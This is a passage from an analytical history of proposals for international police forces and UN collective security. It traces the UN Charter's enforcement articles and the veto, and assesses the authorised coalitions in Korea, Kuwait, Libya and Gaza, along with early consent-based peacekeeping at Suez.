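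Carr's remedy was not obviously better. He compared peaceful change to wage bargaining, in which employers make concessions because the workers might strike. Dissatisfied states would win concessions because they might fight. In his first edition he called the Munich agreement of 1938 the nearest recent approach to such a procedure, a passage he later cut. Britain, France, Italy and Germany had transferred the Czech borderlands to Germany without letting the Czechs take part in the negotiations, and Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months. An equity tribunal would at least have had to hear the Czechs. Carr was probably right that power would influence any tribunal, but that is a poor reason to settle disputes openly by power.

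The society's German branch opened while Germany was still a democracy. Other organisations of its kind could not work under the Nazis, but the regime tolerated this one and occasionally encouraged it. Its leader was Friedrich Haselmayr, a senior officer in the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. The Nazi government had no intention of giving its aircraft to an international police force. But it probably found the proposal for an equity tribunal useful, because a respectable foreign society was saying that treaties such as Versailles might be unjust and ought to change.

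The branch was dissolved in the middle of 1938, a few months after Germany annexed Austria. By then Davies was calling Hitler "the Bandit Dictator." Over the following year he spoke in the Lords for faster rearmament and a British alliance with the Soviet Union, although he had designed his police force to make such alliances unnecessary.

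## The United Nations Charter and the forces that were never supplied

Franklin Roosevelt thought the League had failed because it tried to satisfy too many states. From 1942 he proposed that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should police the world, each mainly in its own region. All other states, friends as well as enemies, would keep nothing more powerful than a rifle. In May 1942 he told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that France and Czechoslovakia would be among the disarmed states, and that the "Four Policemen" would enforce disarmament by inspection.

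Four states with all the heavy weapons could have stopped a small one from attacking its neighbour. But Roosevelt's plan did almost nothing to prevent capture by the great powers, because they would have controlled the police force from the start. They might have restrained each other, but each could have acted fairly freely in the region it policed, and Stalin would have policed Poland. The powers were also already working out who would vote with whom. Roosevelt told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that China would side with America in any serious conflict with Russia. Churchill suspected that the Americans wanted China's vote to break up the British Empire.

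*The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) describes how Roosevelt presented his idea of four policemen to Stalin at Tehran in 1943. Stalin doubted that Europeans would accept China as a policeman and suggested separate committees for Europe and the Far East. American critics feared a new version of the alliance that had policed Europe after Napoleon. In 1944 the State Department made the four policemen permanent members of a council that would also include smaller states. France later became the fifth permanent member.

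Ely Culbertson, a champion bridge player, tried to design a world police force that no single nation could capture. His wartime plan for a World Federation, whose mathematics Bertrand Russell checked, gave each major nation a fixed share of the force. The United States had the largest national share, at 20%. A "mobile corps" recruited from the smaller nations had 22%, so it could in theory beat any single national contingent.

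The quotas would have worked only if one state rebelled alone. If the United States had joined with a power that held 15%, the mobile corps would have faced a force more than one and a half times its size. It would have needed help from the other national contingents, whose governments might have refused. Time also pointed out that nobody seemed to have checked the logistics. An aggressor that had already overrun its neighbour would hold strong defensive positions, while the mobile corps would have to cross an ocean to reach them.

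Culbertson knew that a police force acts only under orders, so he gave his federation a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Time credited him with thinking the idea through to a world government, but concluded that the four victorious powers would dominate it. The first world president would be American and the second British, each serving six years. Even an incorruptible mobile corps would have taken its orders from a government those powers controlled.

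### From an invasion to a United Nations army

Governments signed the United Nations Charter at San Francisco in June 1945. The League's Council could only advise its members to send troops, but the Charter obliges all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Security Council was supposed to use this power if one state invaded another.

The Security Council determines under Article 39 whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms, and the Council does not have to consult a court. It can call for a ceasefire under Article 40 while it considers what to do. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport and diplomatic relations. If it thinks these would fail, it can use air, sea and land forces under Article 42 without trying sanctions first.

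Article 43 was supposed to provide the forces. Each member promised to make troops, assistance and rights of passage available when the Council called for them, but only under a special agreement that its own legislature or government would have to ratify. The agreement would specify how many troops the state owed, how ready they had to be and where they would be stationed, so each state would decide in advance how much the Council could ask it to lend.

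Article 47 created a Military Staff Committee to advise the Council and direct its forces strategically. The committee consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, or their representatives. A British minister explained in Hansard (1947) that the committee invites other states to join its work only when it needs them. The Charter provided the permanent military organisation France had wanted in 1919, but it belonged to the five great powers.

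Article 27 gives the Council's permanent members their veto. The Council began with eleven members and now has fifteen. Its decisions need nine votes, and a permanent member can block any that is not procedural by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against an invasion it has launched.

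Article 2(7) forbids the United Nations to intervene in matters that are essentially domestic, which protects states against domination. But the article makes an exception for enforcement measures, and the Council decides what counts as a threat to international peace. If it finds that a civil war is such a threat, it can send troops. The temptation to use this exception is considerable, because most wars are now internal. Kaysen and Rathjens's *The case for a UN force* counts 56 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2000, only three of them between states.

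Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. States must report their actions but need no permission. Geib links this article to the Latin American governments and the United States, which wanted to protect a regional defence arrangement from a veto. If the Council is deadlocked, the victim and its allies can still fight. However, an aggressor can also claim self-defence, and a deadlocked Council cannot reject the claim.

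### The Military Staff Committee, 1946–48

In February 1946 the Council asked the committee to work out what Article 43 would mean in practice, and it reported on 30 April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a record of how the organisation has applied that article, reproduces the report with each delegation's position.

The five permanent members agreed that the force would consist of national units and that they would initially supply most of it. They also agreed that the troops would stay under their own governments' command until the Council called on them, and even then would keep their own officers and discipline. The commander of each contingent could communicate directly with his government "on all matters."

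That last provision would have made the force unreliable in Morgenthau's sense, because a general with orders from the Council could ask his own government for different ones. Something similar happened in Somalia in 1993, when, according to Kaysen and Rathjens, some national contingents did not respond to their field commanders because their governments had sent conflicting instructions. France and China also wanted states to be able to withdraw their troops for self-defence or in a national emergency, but the other three powers refused.

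The most serious dispute was over what each great power should contribute. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, in which one state might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union wanted contributions of equal size and composition, with exceptions only if the Council approved them, and it could veto any exception. Without one, the power with the least to offer in each branch would set the limit for the others. If the United States offered three aircraft carriers and China had none, the United States would also supply none.

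This would have produced a poor fighting force. But the Soviet Union had reason to fear that a force built around American carriers and bombers would be an American force under a United Nations flag. The United States could usually count on a majority in the Council. A motion needed seven of the eleven votes, so the Americans could defeat one without a veto by persuading four other members not to vote for it. Geib cites the political scientist John Stoessinger, who called this advantage the "hidden veto." The United States did not openly veto a motion until 1970.

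The dispute over bases had a similar cause. America, Britain and China wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee that the Council's forces could use a member's available bases. The Soviet Union would accept only specific agreements about assistance and rights of passage, and its text did not mention bases. The Soviet Union also wanted the troops to stay within their own countries when the Council was not using them, except in defeated enemy territory, where it had large occupation forces. The Western powers wanted to station troops anywhere the troops had a legal right to be. Those powers could then have kept troops earmarked for the Council at bases near the Soviet border.

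The two sides also disagreed about when the troops would leave. The Soviet text required them to go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four wanted the Council to set the date. Because each permanent member had a veto, any of them could block an extension under the Soviet rule, whereas under the Western rule a permanent member with troops in the country could reject every proposed date for their withdrawal. The Soviet rule therefore gave better protection against a police force staying on as an occupier.

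While debating the report in June 1947, the Council asked the committee how large a force it had in mind. It received three estimates on 30 June, and China agreed with Britain's.

| | Divisions | Aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 |
| Britain | 8 to 12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |

The American aircraft included 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters. The Soviet delegation initially refused to give any numbers, arguing that the Council had to agree on principles first.

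Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote Brian Urquhart, a former senior United Nations official, who said the American figures were what the United States alone would have supplied. But *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman of the Military Staff* (Vasiliev, 1948) calls the delegations' figures estimates of the "overall strength" of the force. Twenty American divisions had about 280,000 men. Kaysen and Rathjens think that stopping aggression on the scale of Korea or Iraq takes several hundred thousand troops, so the American estimate was roughly right for a war against a medium-sized state. None of the three forces could have defeated the Soviet Union or the United States, but both countries could veto any action against themselves.

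The Council provisionally adopted most of the articles the committee had agreed on, but it could not agree on whether contributions should be equal. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947 and never resumed it. The Soviet delegation submitted its estimate by the end of that month, and a subcommittee spent the rest of the year trying to reconcile the figures. In July 1948 Vasiliev, the Soviet general who chaired the Military Staff Committee, told the Council that the committee could go no further until the Council agreed on the principles.

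No state has ever signed an agreement under Article 43. Secretary-General Trygve Lie proposed a small guard force in 1948, but the Soviet Union strongly opposed it. When the Security Council later wanted armies for Korea and Kuwait, it had to authorise coalitions instead.

The deadlock probably mattered less for relations between the great powers than for everyone else. Even perfect agreements would not have let the Council act against one of its five permanent members. But a force that already existed might have responded more quickly to an attack by a smaller state, and no single country would have had to lead it. Governments might still not have sent their contingents when the Council called for them. A treaty would have obliged them to, but a treaty also obliged the League's members to cut off all trade with Italy in 1935, and they cut off only some of it.

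### Why the great powers wanted a veto

The United States, like the Soviet Union, wanted a veto. According to Geib, Secretary of State Cordell Hull told leading senators that the United States had proposed it for its own benefit. He thought the organisation would have far too little public support without it. Some State Department planners had earlier suggested ending the rule of unanimity, but no top official pressed for this.

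The great powers disagreed mainly about how far the veto should extend. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, the Soviet delegates insisted that a great power should be able to vote on every dispute, including its own. They believed strong forces abroad still wanted to destroy the Soviet Union, and saw unanimity as protection against a coalition. The British and Americans accepted a veto over force but thought a party to a dispute should abstain when the Council discussed a peaceful settlement. Stalin agreed to this at Yalta, and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia received their own seats in the United Nations.

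At San Francisco the Soviet delegation reopened the question by claiming that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, because discussion could have major political consequences. The other great powers rejected this claim, since the Council could hardly decide whether to deal with a dispute it was not allowed to discuss, and the Soviets gave way.

Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister and an adviser to Churchill, made the best contemporary case for unanimity. He admitted that it might have the effect "of stopping action where it may be wise, or even necessary." But he thought a clash with the Soviet Union over the issue would be worse, and that confidence might grow until the powers could agree on something better. He also claimed, wrongly, that unanimity would prevent Russia from doing anything that Britain and America had not approved. The veto blocks only action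 by the Council, so Russia could still act on its own.

### Ukraine, Gaza and the case for the veto

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day Russia, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, vetoed a resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded that it withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The veto prevented the Council, the body responsible for stopping such attacks, from even formally deploring one of the clearest cases of interstate violence since 1945.

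The exemption also covers the friends of permanent members. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six resolutions on Israel's war in Gaza, most of which demanded a ceasefire. All fourteen other members of the Security Council voted for the last one. The American government objected that the resolution did not condemn Hamas, whose attack had started the war, or recognise Israel's right to defend itself. The votes show how a permanent member can protect a state that has no veto, although the war in Gaza is not a simple case of one state attacking another.

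Defenders of the veto reply that nobody can police a great power anyway. The war in Ukraine supports their argument. America and its allies could have fought for Ukraine without a Council vote, since Article 51 permits collective defence. They sent weapons and money but refused to send their armies or enforce a no-fly zone, because they feared a war with a nuclear power. President Biden said that a direct fight between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Even if Russia had had no veto, member states would probably have disobeyed a Council order to drive its army out. If they had obeyed, the police operation might have killed far more people than the invasion.

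The veto also stops some great powers from using the Council against another. From Washington's point of view, the American vetoes over Gaza served this purpose. Without them, a majority could have gone on to order sanctions against Israel, which the United States would have been legally bound to apply. Many people would welcome such sanctions, but a government that expects to lose such votes might leave the organisation, as Germany and Japan left the League. No permanent member has yet left the United Nations.

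These arguments justify a veto over force much better than a veto over everything else. The resolution on Ukraine did not order any state to fight Russia. A finding that Russia was the aggressor would have carried little risk of a world war, and it would have made it harder for other governments to treat the facts as disputed. The Soviet delegates at San Francisco had argued that such findings lead to demands for action. That is true, but the other powers accepted the same risk when they refused a veto over discussion.

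Sanctions fall in between. They rarely start a world war, but they can be expensive for the states that impose them, and a great power is unlikely to accept an order for sanctions against itself or a close ally.

The veto lets each of the five permanent members stop the others from turning the Security Council against it. The other 188 members of the United Nations have only a weaker protection. Since a decision needs nine votes, seven of the ten elected members can block anything the five want by refusing to support it. But each elected member serves for only two years, and a small state that depends on American loans or Chinese trade may find it hard to refuse.

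### Attempts to change it

An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of the five can block an amendment that would abolish its veto. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch asked for an exception to the veto for atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused.

Most reformers now ask for restraint. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The same year, a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against credible action to prevent or end such crimes. More than 120 states have signed, including France and Britain, but America, Russia and China have not. Each state judges for itself what is credible, so even a signatory could find a reason to vote no.

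Others have tried to move the question to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. The Assembly claimed a larger role in 1950, when it recommended that members keep troops ready for the United Nations to use if the Council could not act. After Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which Russia could not block because the decision was procedural. On 2 March, less than a week after the veto, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression, but it could not order sanctions or send troops.

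That April the Assembly also adopted Liechtenstein's proposal to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The prospect of a public debate may discourage a few vetoes that a government would be embarrassed to defend, but the later American vetoes over Gaza suggest that it does not discourage a government determined to use its veto.

Plans to enlarge the Council could produce more vetoes. The African Union opposes the veto in principle but wants new African permanent members to have it as long as others do. In September 2024 the United States supported two permanent seats for African states, without a veto. The same month, governments at a United Nations summit promised to try harder to agree on the veto's future, including limits on its scope and use. They did not commit to any particular limit, and the five current permanent members still have the veto they received in 1945.

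## Wars fought by coalitions the Security Council authorised

Without the forces that Article 43 was supposed to provide, the Security Council has to rely on states that volunteer to stop an invasion, and it controls them through little more than a few lines in a resolution.

### Korea and the 38th parallel

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat, so it was not there to veto a response. Two days after the invasion, the Council recommended in *Security Council resolution 83* (1950) that members help South Korea "repel the armed attack and to restore international peace and security in the area." The resolution received seven votes, the minimum needed at the time, including one from the Nationalist government. Yugoslavia voted against it, and Egypt and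 India did not take part. President Truman had ordered American ships and aircraft into action before the vote.

On 7 July the UN Security Council recommended that contributors place their forces under "a unified command under the United States" and asked the United States to choose the commander. Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, who took orders from Washington. Sixteen countries eventually sent combat troops, but Americans and South Koreans did most of the fighting.

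By the end of September MacArthur had repelled the attack and driven the North Koreans back to about the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. But the Council had also spoken of restoring peace and security in the area, which could mean restoring the border or removing the state that had violated it.

Washington preferred the second reading. The National Security Council's *The Position of the United States with Respect to Korea* lists a united and independent Korea among American objectives as defined in April 1948. By 25 August 1950, when the North Koreans still held most of the South, State Department officials agreed that MacArthur already had authority to land troops north of the parallel (Barco, *United States Courses of Action in Korea*, 1950). *Re-examining the Truman Administration's Decision to Cross the 38th Parallel* (2025) argues that the administration agreed on crossing before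 it formally approved the policy in September. So it seems wrong to blame the expansion of the war on MacArthur's ambition alone.

Washington gave MacArthur permission to cross into North Korea on 27 September, according to the official U.S. Army history of the war, chapters of which are reproduced on Korean War Online. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Council in August and could veto a resolution there, so the Americans took the question to the General Assembly. On 7 October, about a week after South Korean troops had crossed, the Assembly recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stable conditions throughout Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already sent MacArthur a draft of the resolution and told him that their government took it as support for operations in the north. A later chapter of the history describes the Assembly as having "tacitly confirmed" an authority he already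 held.

China had warned publicly that it would not stand idly by if American forces crossed into North Korea. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* estimates that 80,000 Chinese soldiers entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November. They drove MacArthur's forces back below Seoul, and the war ended in July 1953 close to where it had begun.

The decision to cross the 38th parallel has defenders. CFR Education's *Korean War in 1950 (UNSC)* quotes Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations, who finds it hard to imagine any commander simply halting at that point. A beaten army that escapes over a border can come back, but a coalition can guard the border. The attempt to unify Korea failed and brought nearly three more years of war.

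The Security Council could not have stopped MacArthur without American consent, because its permission had no end date and the United States could veto any resolution to withdraw it. The American lawyer David Caron later called this the "reverse veto," because it prevents the other members from ending an operation already under way.

The allies had some influence because Washington wanted to keep their support. In February 1951, as the coalition approached the 38th parallel again, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked the Defense Secretary to consider limiting MacArthur's advance, partly to calm worried members of the United Nations. Truman dismissed MacArthur that April for publicly opposing his policy. Both checks on MacArthur depended on the American government's willingness to restrain itself.

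The Soviet Union never repeated its boycott. To get around future vetoes, the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt "Uniting for Peace" on 3 November 1950. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting against an apparent threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter immediately and recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or aggression. Any nine members of the Council (originally seven) or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session within 24 hours. In February 1951 the Assembly used this procedure to find that China had committed aggression in Korea.

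The Soviet Union objected that the Charter reserves enforcement for the Council. The Americans replied that the Assembly would only recommend action, which no state had to take. This is a fair legal defence, but it means the Assembly can give a coalition nothing more than approval. Washington could get that approval easily in 1950, when most of the sixty members were friendly to it, but it became harder to get as former colonies joined.

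### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation within a week. The Council first ordered sanctions. On 29 November, in Resolution 678, it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. These states could use force to uphold the Council's earlier demands and, as in Korea, to restore peace and security in the area. Twelve members voted in favour, including the Soviet Union. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

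General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American forces and most of the other Western ones, while Prince Khaled bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia commanded the Arab forces. Neither commander answered to the Council, which asked only that the governments involved keep it informed. The United States supplied well over half the troops. Its allies, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of an estimated $61 billion in American costs.

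The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then freed Kuwait in a four-day ground campaign. President George H. W. Bush stopped the war on 28 February, although the road to Baghdad was largely open. In *A World Transformed* (1998), he and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone beyond the United Nations mandate and broken up the coalition. The Arab governments had joined to free Kuwait, and some would probably have left if the aim had changed. Bush and Scowcroft also feared a long occupation.

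The 1991 Gulf War is the best case for authorised coalitions. A large army reversed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait within seven months and then stopped. The mandate helped, because governments that wanted a limited war could point to its purpose. But the decision to stop was Bush's, and a bolder president could have used the mandate's wording to argue that peace in the area required a new government in Baghdad.

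In 2003, George W. Bush's administration and the British government argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this revived the permission to use force in Resolution 678. France, Russia and China disagreed, but they could not have cancelled the resolution because the United States and Britain could each have vetoed its repeal.

### Aid and votes on the Council

Yemen lost American aid after it voted against Resolution 678. An American diplomat reportedly told its ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast. China abstained, and the United States unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to it immediately after the vote, according to the American congressman Henry Gonzalez, cited in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021).

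These cases may not be typical, since they come from an exceptional war. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for a general pattern in American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country's aid while it was on the Council with its aid at other times, after allowing for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. Membership raised American aid by about 59% (a coefficient of 0.466 on the logarithm of aid). Development aid from the United Nations rose by 8%, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

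The 59% figure is also fairly uncertain, as it is significant only at the 10% level, but the pattern behind it is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years and nearly 170% more in the busiest ones. Countries campaign for a seat years in advance, so they can't know which crises will occur during their term. Aid also rose in the year of a country's election and fell back soon after it left the Council, which is hard to explain if donors were simply responding to its poverty.

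The typical Security Council member could expect an extra $16 million a year in aid from the United States, or $45 million in an important year, in 1996 dollars. UNICEF, whose directors have all been American since 1947, also gave members 63% more in important years.

The largest percentages partly reflect countries that went from receiving no aid to receiving some. When Kuziemko and Werker excluded years without aid, the increase in important years fell to about 40%, though it remained statistically significant. They also could not show that the money changed any votes. Nobody knows how a member would have voted without it, and governments usually learn whether a resolution will pass before putting it to a vote.

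Dreher and colleagues came closer by collecting 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42% more American aid, while those that disagreed even once received no significant increase. The increase was still about a third after the researchers allowed for how closely a country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly. They made this adjustment because Washington may give more to its friends, who also tend to vote with it.

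They also found that friendly countries tended to get aid directly from Washington. Tanzania's rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Countries with less friendly governments tended to get loans from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund, where American influence is harder for voters to see. Guinea's World Bank money rose by $145 million in 2001, the year it won a seat. Other donors may also give Council members more aid, since *UN Security Council membership* (2023) cites findings of extra aid from Japan and Germany. Rich countries may also use aid to win seats themselves. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states which give more aid are more likely to win election.

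A government preparing for war wants more than a legal majority in the Security Council, so it has a reason to pay for elected members' votes even though they carry little formal power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the voting power and each elected member less than 0.2%. But Dreher and colleagues cite evidence that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

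The votes are also cheap compared with a war. If the United States, Britain and France agree, they need six more votes. At $45 million each, these would cost $270 million a year, less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the Gulf War. These sums suggest that poor elected members are a weak check on the permanent five.

In 2003, Guinea and five other undecided elected members of the Council came under heavy pressure to support an invasion of Iraq, amid reports that Washington had promised rich rewards. The United States and Britain could not find the nine votes they needed and withdrew their draft resolution. The elected members had denied them the Council's approval, but the two countries invaded anyway.

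### Libya

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, who sent his army to retake the cities he had lost. Libya had not attacked another state, so to act, the Council had to treat internal violence as a threat to international peace. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March, as Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973.

In March 2011, Security Council Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack in Libya and to enforce a ban on flights, but it excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. France, Britain and the United States began bombing two days later. By the end of the month, NATO had taken command of the operation under the Canadian general Charles Bouchard.

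The first strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and that NATO should continue its operations while he remained. Aircraft kept attacking his forces as the rebels advanced, and France gave the rebels weapons. Tripoli fell in August. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy, and rebels captured and killed him. The Council ended its authorisation with effect from 31 October.

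The Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the government had not checked whether the threat to civilians in Libya was as great as people claimed, and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. The committee thought Britain could have paused to seek a political settlement once Benghazi was safe. The government replied that Gaddafi had the means and the motive to carry out his threats. His forces also besieged Misrata for months after Benghazi was safe, so a pause in March would have left many other civilians in danger.

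The coalition's defenders make a serious argument that protecting people from a government that is killing them may require removing that government. This also makes a mandate to stop violence within a state hard to limit. When one state invades another, an international police force can stop at the border, although MacArthur did not do so in Korea. A civil war offers no such stopping point, and protecting one side from the other's army helps that side win.

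A force limited to stopping violence between states would have stayed out of Libya. It would have avoided responsibility for the militias and second civil war that followed, but it would also have done nothing if Gaddafi's soldiers had massacred people in Benghazi. The coalition that freed Kuwait kept to the same limit in March 1991, when it let Saddam Hussein crush an uprising that President George H. W. Bush had encouraged.

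Nobody outside the coalition could have ended the bombing of Libya in 2011. NATO decides by consensus, so any ally could in principle have blocked the operation, but those that disliked it, such as Germany, stayed out instead. In the Security Council, three of the states doing the bombing were permanent members and could veto any resolution to stop it.

In November 2011, Brazil proposed a remedy called "responsibility while protecting." States would exhaust peaceful means first, and any mandate would limit the operation and its duration. The Council would also have better procedures for monitoring how states interpreted the mandate. Western governments worried about delay and about diplomats supervising a military campaign. Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea. Monitoring would have made excesses harder to deny, but stopping them would still have required a Council resolution, which any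 permanent member could veto.

Russia and China, which had let Resolution 1973 pass, vetoed a much milder resolution on Syria that October, and Russia cited Libya as a reason. Global Governance Forum's *Peace and Security* describes a similar worry about the international force in Afghanistan. An operation loses legitimacy if people think it mainly serves the states that supply it. Distrust caused by one operation can prevent the next, even where the need is greater.

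### Gaza

The UN Security Council authorised a temporary International Stabilization Force for Gaza on 17 November 2025, five weeks after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Its *Resolution 2803 (2025)* also welcomed the creation of a Board of Peace to run the territory's transition, and the attached plan names President Donald Trump as the board's chair. The force may use "all necessary measures" under a command "acceptable to" the board and under the board's strategic guidance.

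The force is to help secure the borders, protect civilians and humanitarian aid, train Palestinian police, and ensure that Hamas and other groups give up their weapons. It may also take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan, which makes its mandate easy to expand. Voluntary contributions from governments and donors will fund it. Israel's army is to withdraw from all but a security perimeter as the territory is demilitarised, but the army must agree to the schedule. Independent monitors will verify the disarmament, but the plan provides no similar check on the withdrawal.

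Thirteen members voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025), records their reasons. The American delegate said voting against the resolution meant voting to return to war. Algeria hoped the force would enable Israel to withdraw completely, and Panama thought the scale of the suffering justified an imperfect text. China complained that the resolution was vague about the board and the force and gave the United Nations no effective role. Russia warned that the enforcement tasks could make the force a party to the conflict, and said no potential contributor had agreed to them. Even supporters such as Pakistan had asked in vain for a clearer mandate and a path to Palestinian statehood.

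Commentators are similarly divided. JCFA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan* praises the link between Israel's withdrawal and verified disarmament as an essential safeguard for Israel. The Center for Israel Education calls the arrangement essentially a trusteeship and finds it unclear whether the force should fight Hamas. Pro-Palestinian groups call the plan a form of colonialism, according to Mediafax's *Sute de militari vor fi trimiși în Gaza în următoarele săptămâni*. The board's charter doesn't confine it to Gaza, and Free Malaysia Today's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026) notes that this has raised fears that Trump wants a rival to the United Nations.

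More than a year after the vote, no contingent had deployed. Israel's cabinet approved the force in July 2026 but soon suspended the decision. The board had agreed with Hamas on a 15-point plan to disarm Gaza's armed groups and transfer control to a Palestinian administration. An Israeli official said the plan contradicted secret understandings with Washington, according to Ya Libnan's *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (2026). On 29 November, under strong American pressure, the cabinet allowed a small pilot deployment.

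Four days later the force's American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said up to 500 troops would enter Rafah, a ruined city under Israeli control, within 60 days. They would first secure roads and bases, he said in The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*. He gave no date for disarming Hamas. Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have signed agreements to contribute. Kazakhstan and Uganda have also pledged personnel, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel approves pilot deployment of international force in Gaza*. Washington says no American forces will enter Gaza, so the United States will command the force while other countries' troops face most of the physical danger.

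Israel says the force has a single mission, to disarm Hamas, although the Council also told it to protect civilians. JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* reports that Jeffers said nothing his troops did would hinder the Israeli army's response to imminent threats. Since the ceasefire began, Israeli attacks have killed more than 1,700 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, and five Israeli soldiers have died in Gaza. Israel and Hamas accuse each other of violating the agreement. The force is to help the board monitor the ceasefire, but the Council did not set up a court or other independent body to decide who broke it.

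The United States has much of the control over the force, through its president and its general. Yet Israel, which had no seat on the Council, kept the force out for a year because its army controlled the area where the troops would arrive, and the American government had to bargain for entry. Supporters can reasonably say that no force could work in Gaza without Israel's cooperation. But a force that depends on one party for access will struggle to protect civilians from that party.

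The resolution improves on the earlier ones because its authorisation expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts. The board must also send the Council a written report every six months. In Korea, Kuwait and Libya, the coalition's supporters among the permanent members could veto any attempt to end the authorisation. Under this resolution, any permanent member, including Russia or China, can end it by vetoing its renewal. Until then the board's critics on the Council can do little, though the board might give up sooner. Josh Gruenbaum, one of its senior advisers, has warned that without progress it will have to hand its mandate for Gaza's reconstruction back to the United Nations.

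## Peacekeeping with consent, from Suez to today

The Saar force succeeded because everyone involved had agreed to it. In 1956 the United Nations used the same principle to separate armies that were already at war.

Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then told both sides to pull back from the Suez Canal. Egypt had nationalised the canal in July. When Egypt refused to pull back, Britain and France bombed it and landed troops. They vetoed an American resolution in the Security Council, so the matter went to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed an international force, and the Assembly gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to plan it. On 5 November the Assembly created a command for the force by 57 votes to none, with 19 abstentions. Troops began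 arriving ten days later, according to UN Peacekeeping.

The United Nations Emergency Force had 6,073 soldiers at its peak, according to UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024). The invaders left mainly because of American pressure, especially Washington's refusal to help Britain defend the pound until it agreed to leave. But the force made it easier for them to go, because they could say they were handing over to the United Nations. The British and French left by 22 December and the Israelis by the following March. The force then guarded the Egyptian side of the border with Israel for ten years.

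### Hammarskjöld's rules

Hammarskjöld did not want another Korea, where the United Nations had asked one country to run the war. The Assembly appointed the Canadian general E. L. M. Burns as commander, and he reported to the Secretary-General. Ten countries lent contingents and kept paying their soldiers' salaries, but the soldiers took operational orders from Burns. Hammarskjöld set out the lessons in the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation* (1958). According to *Retaining Flexibility*, scholars and officials still treat the study as a founding text of peacekeeping.

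His first rule was consent. The United Nations could not station troops in a country unless its government agreed, and it could not use a member's soldiers unless that member offered them.

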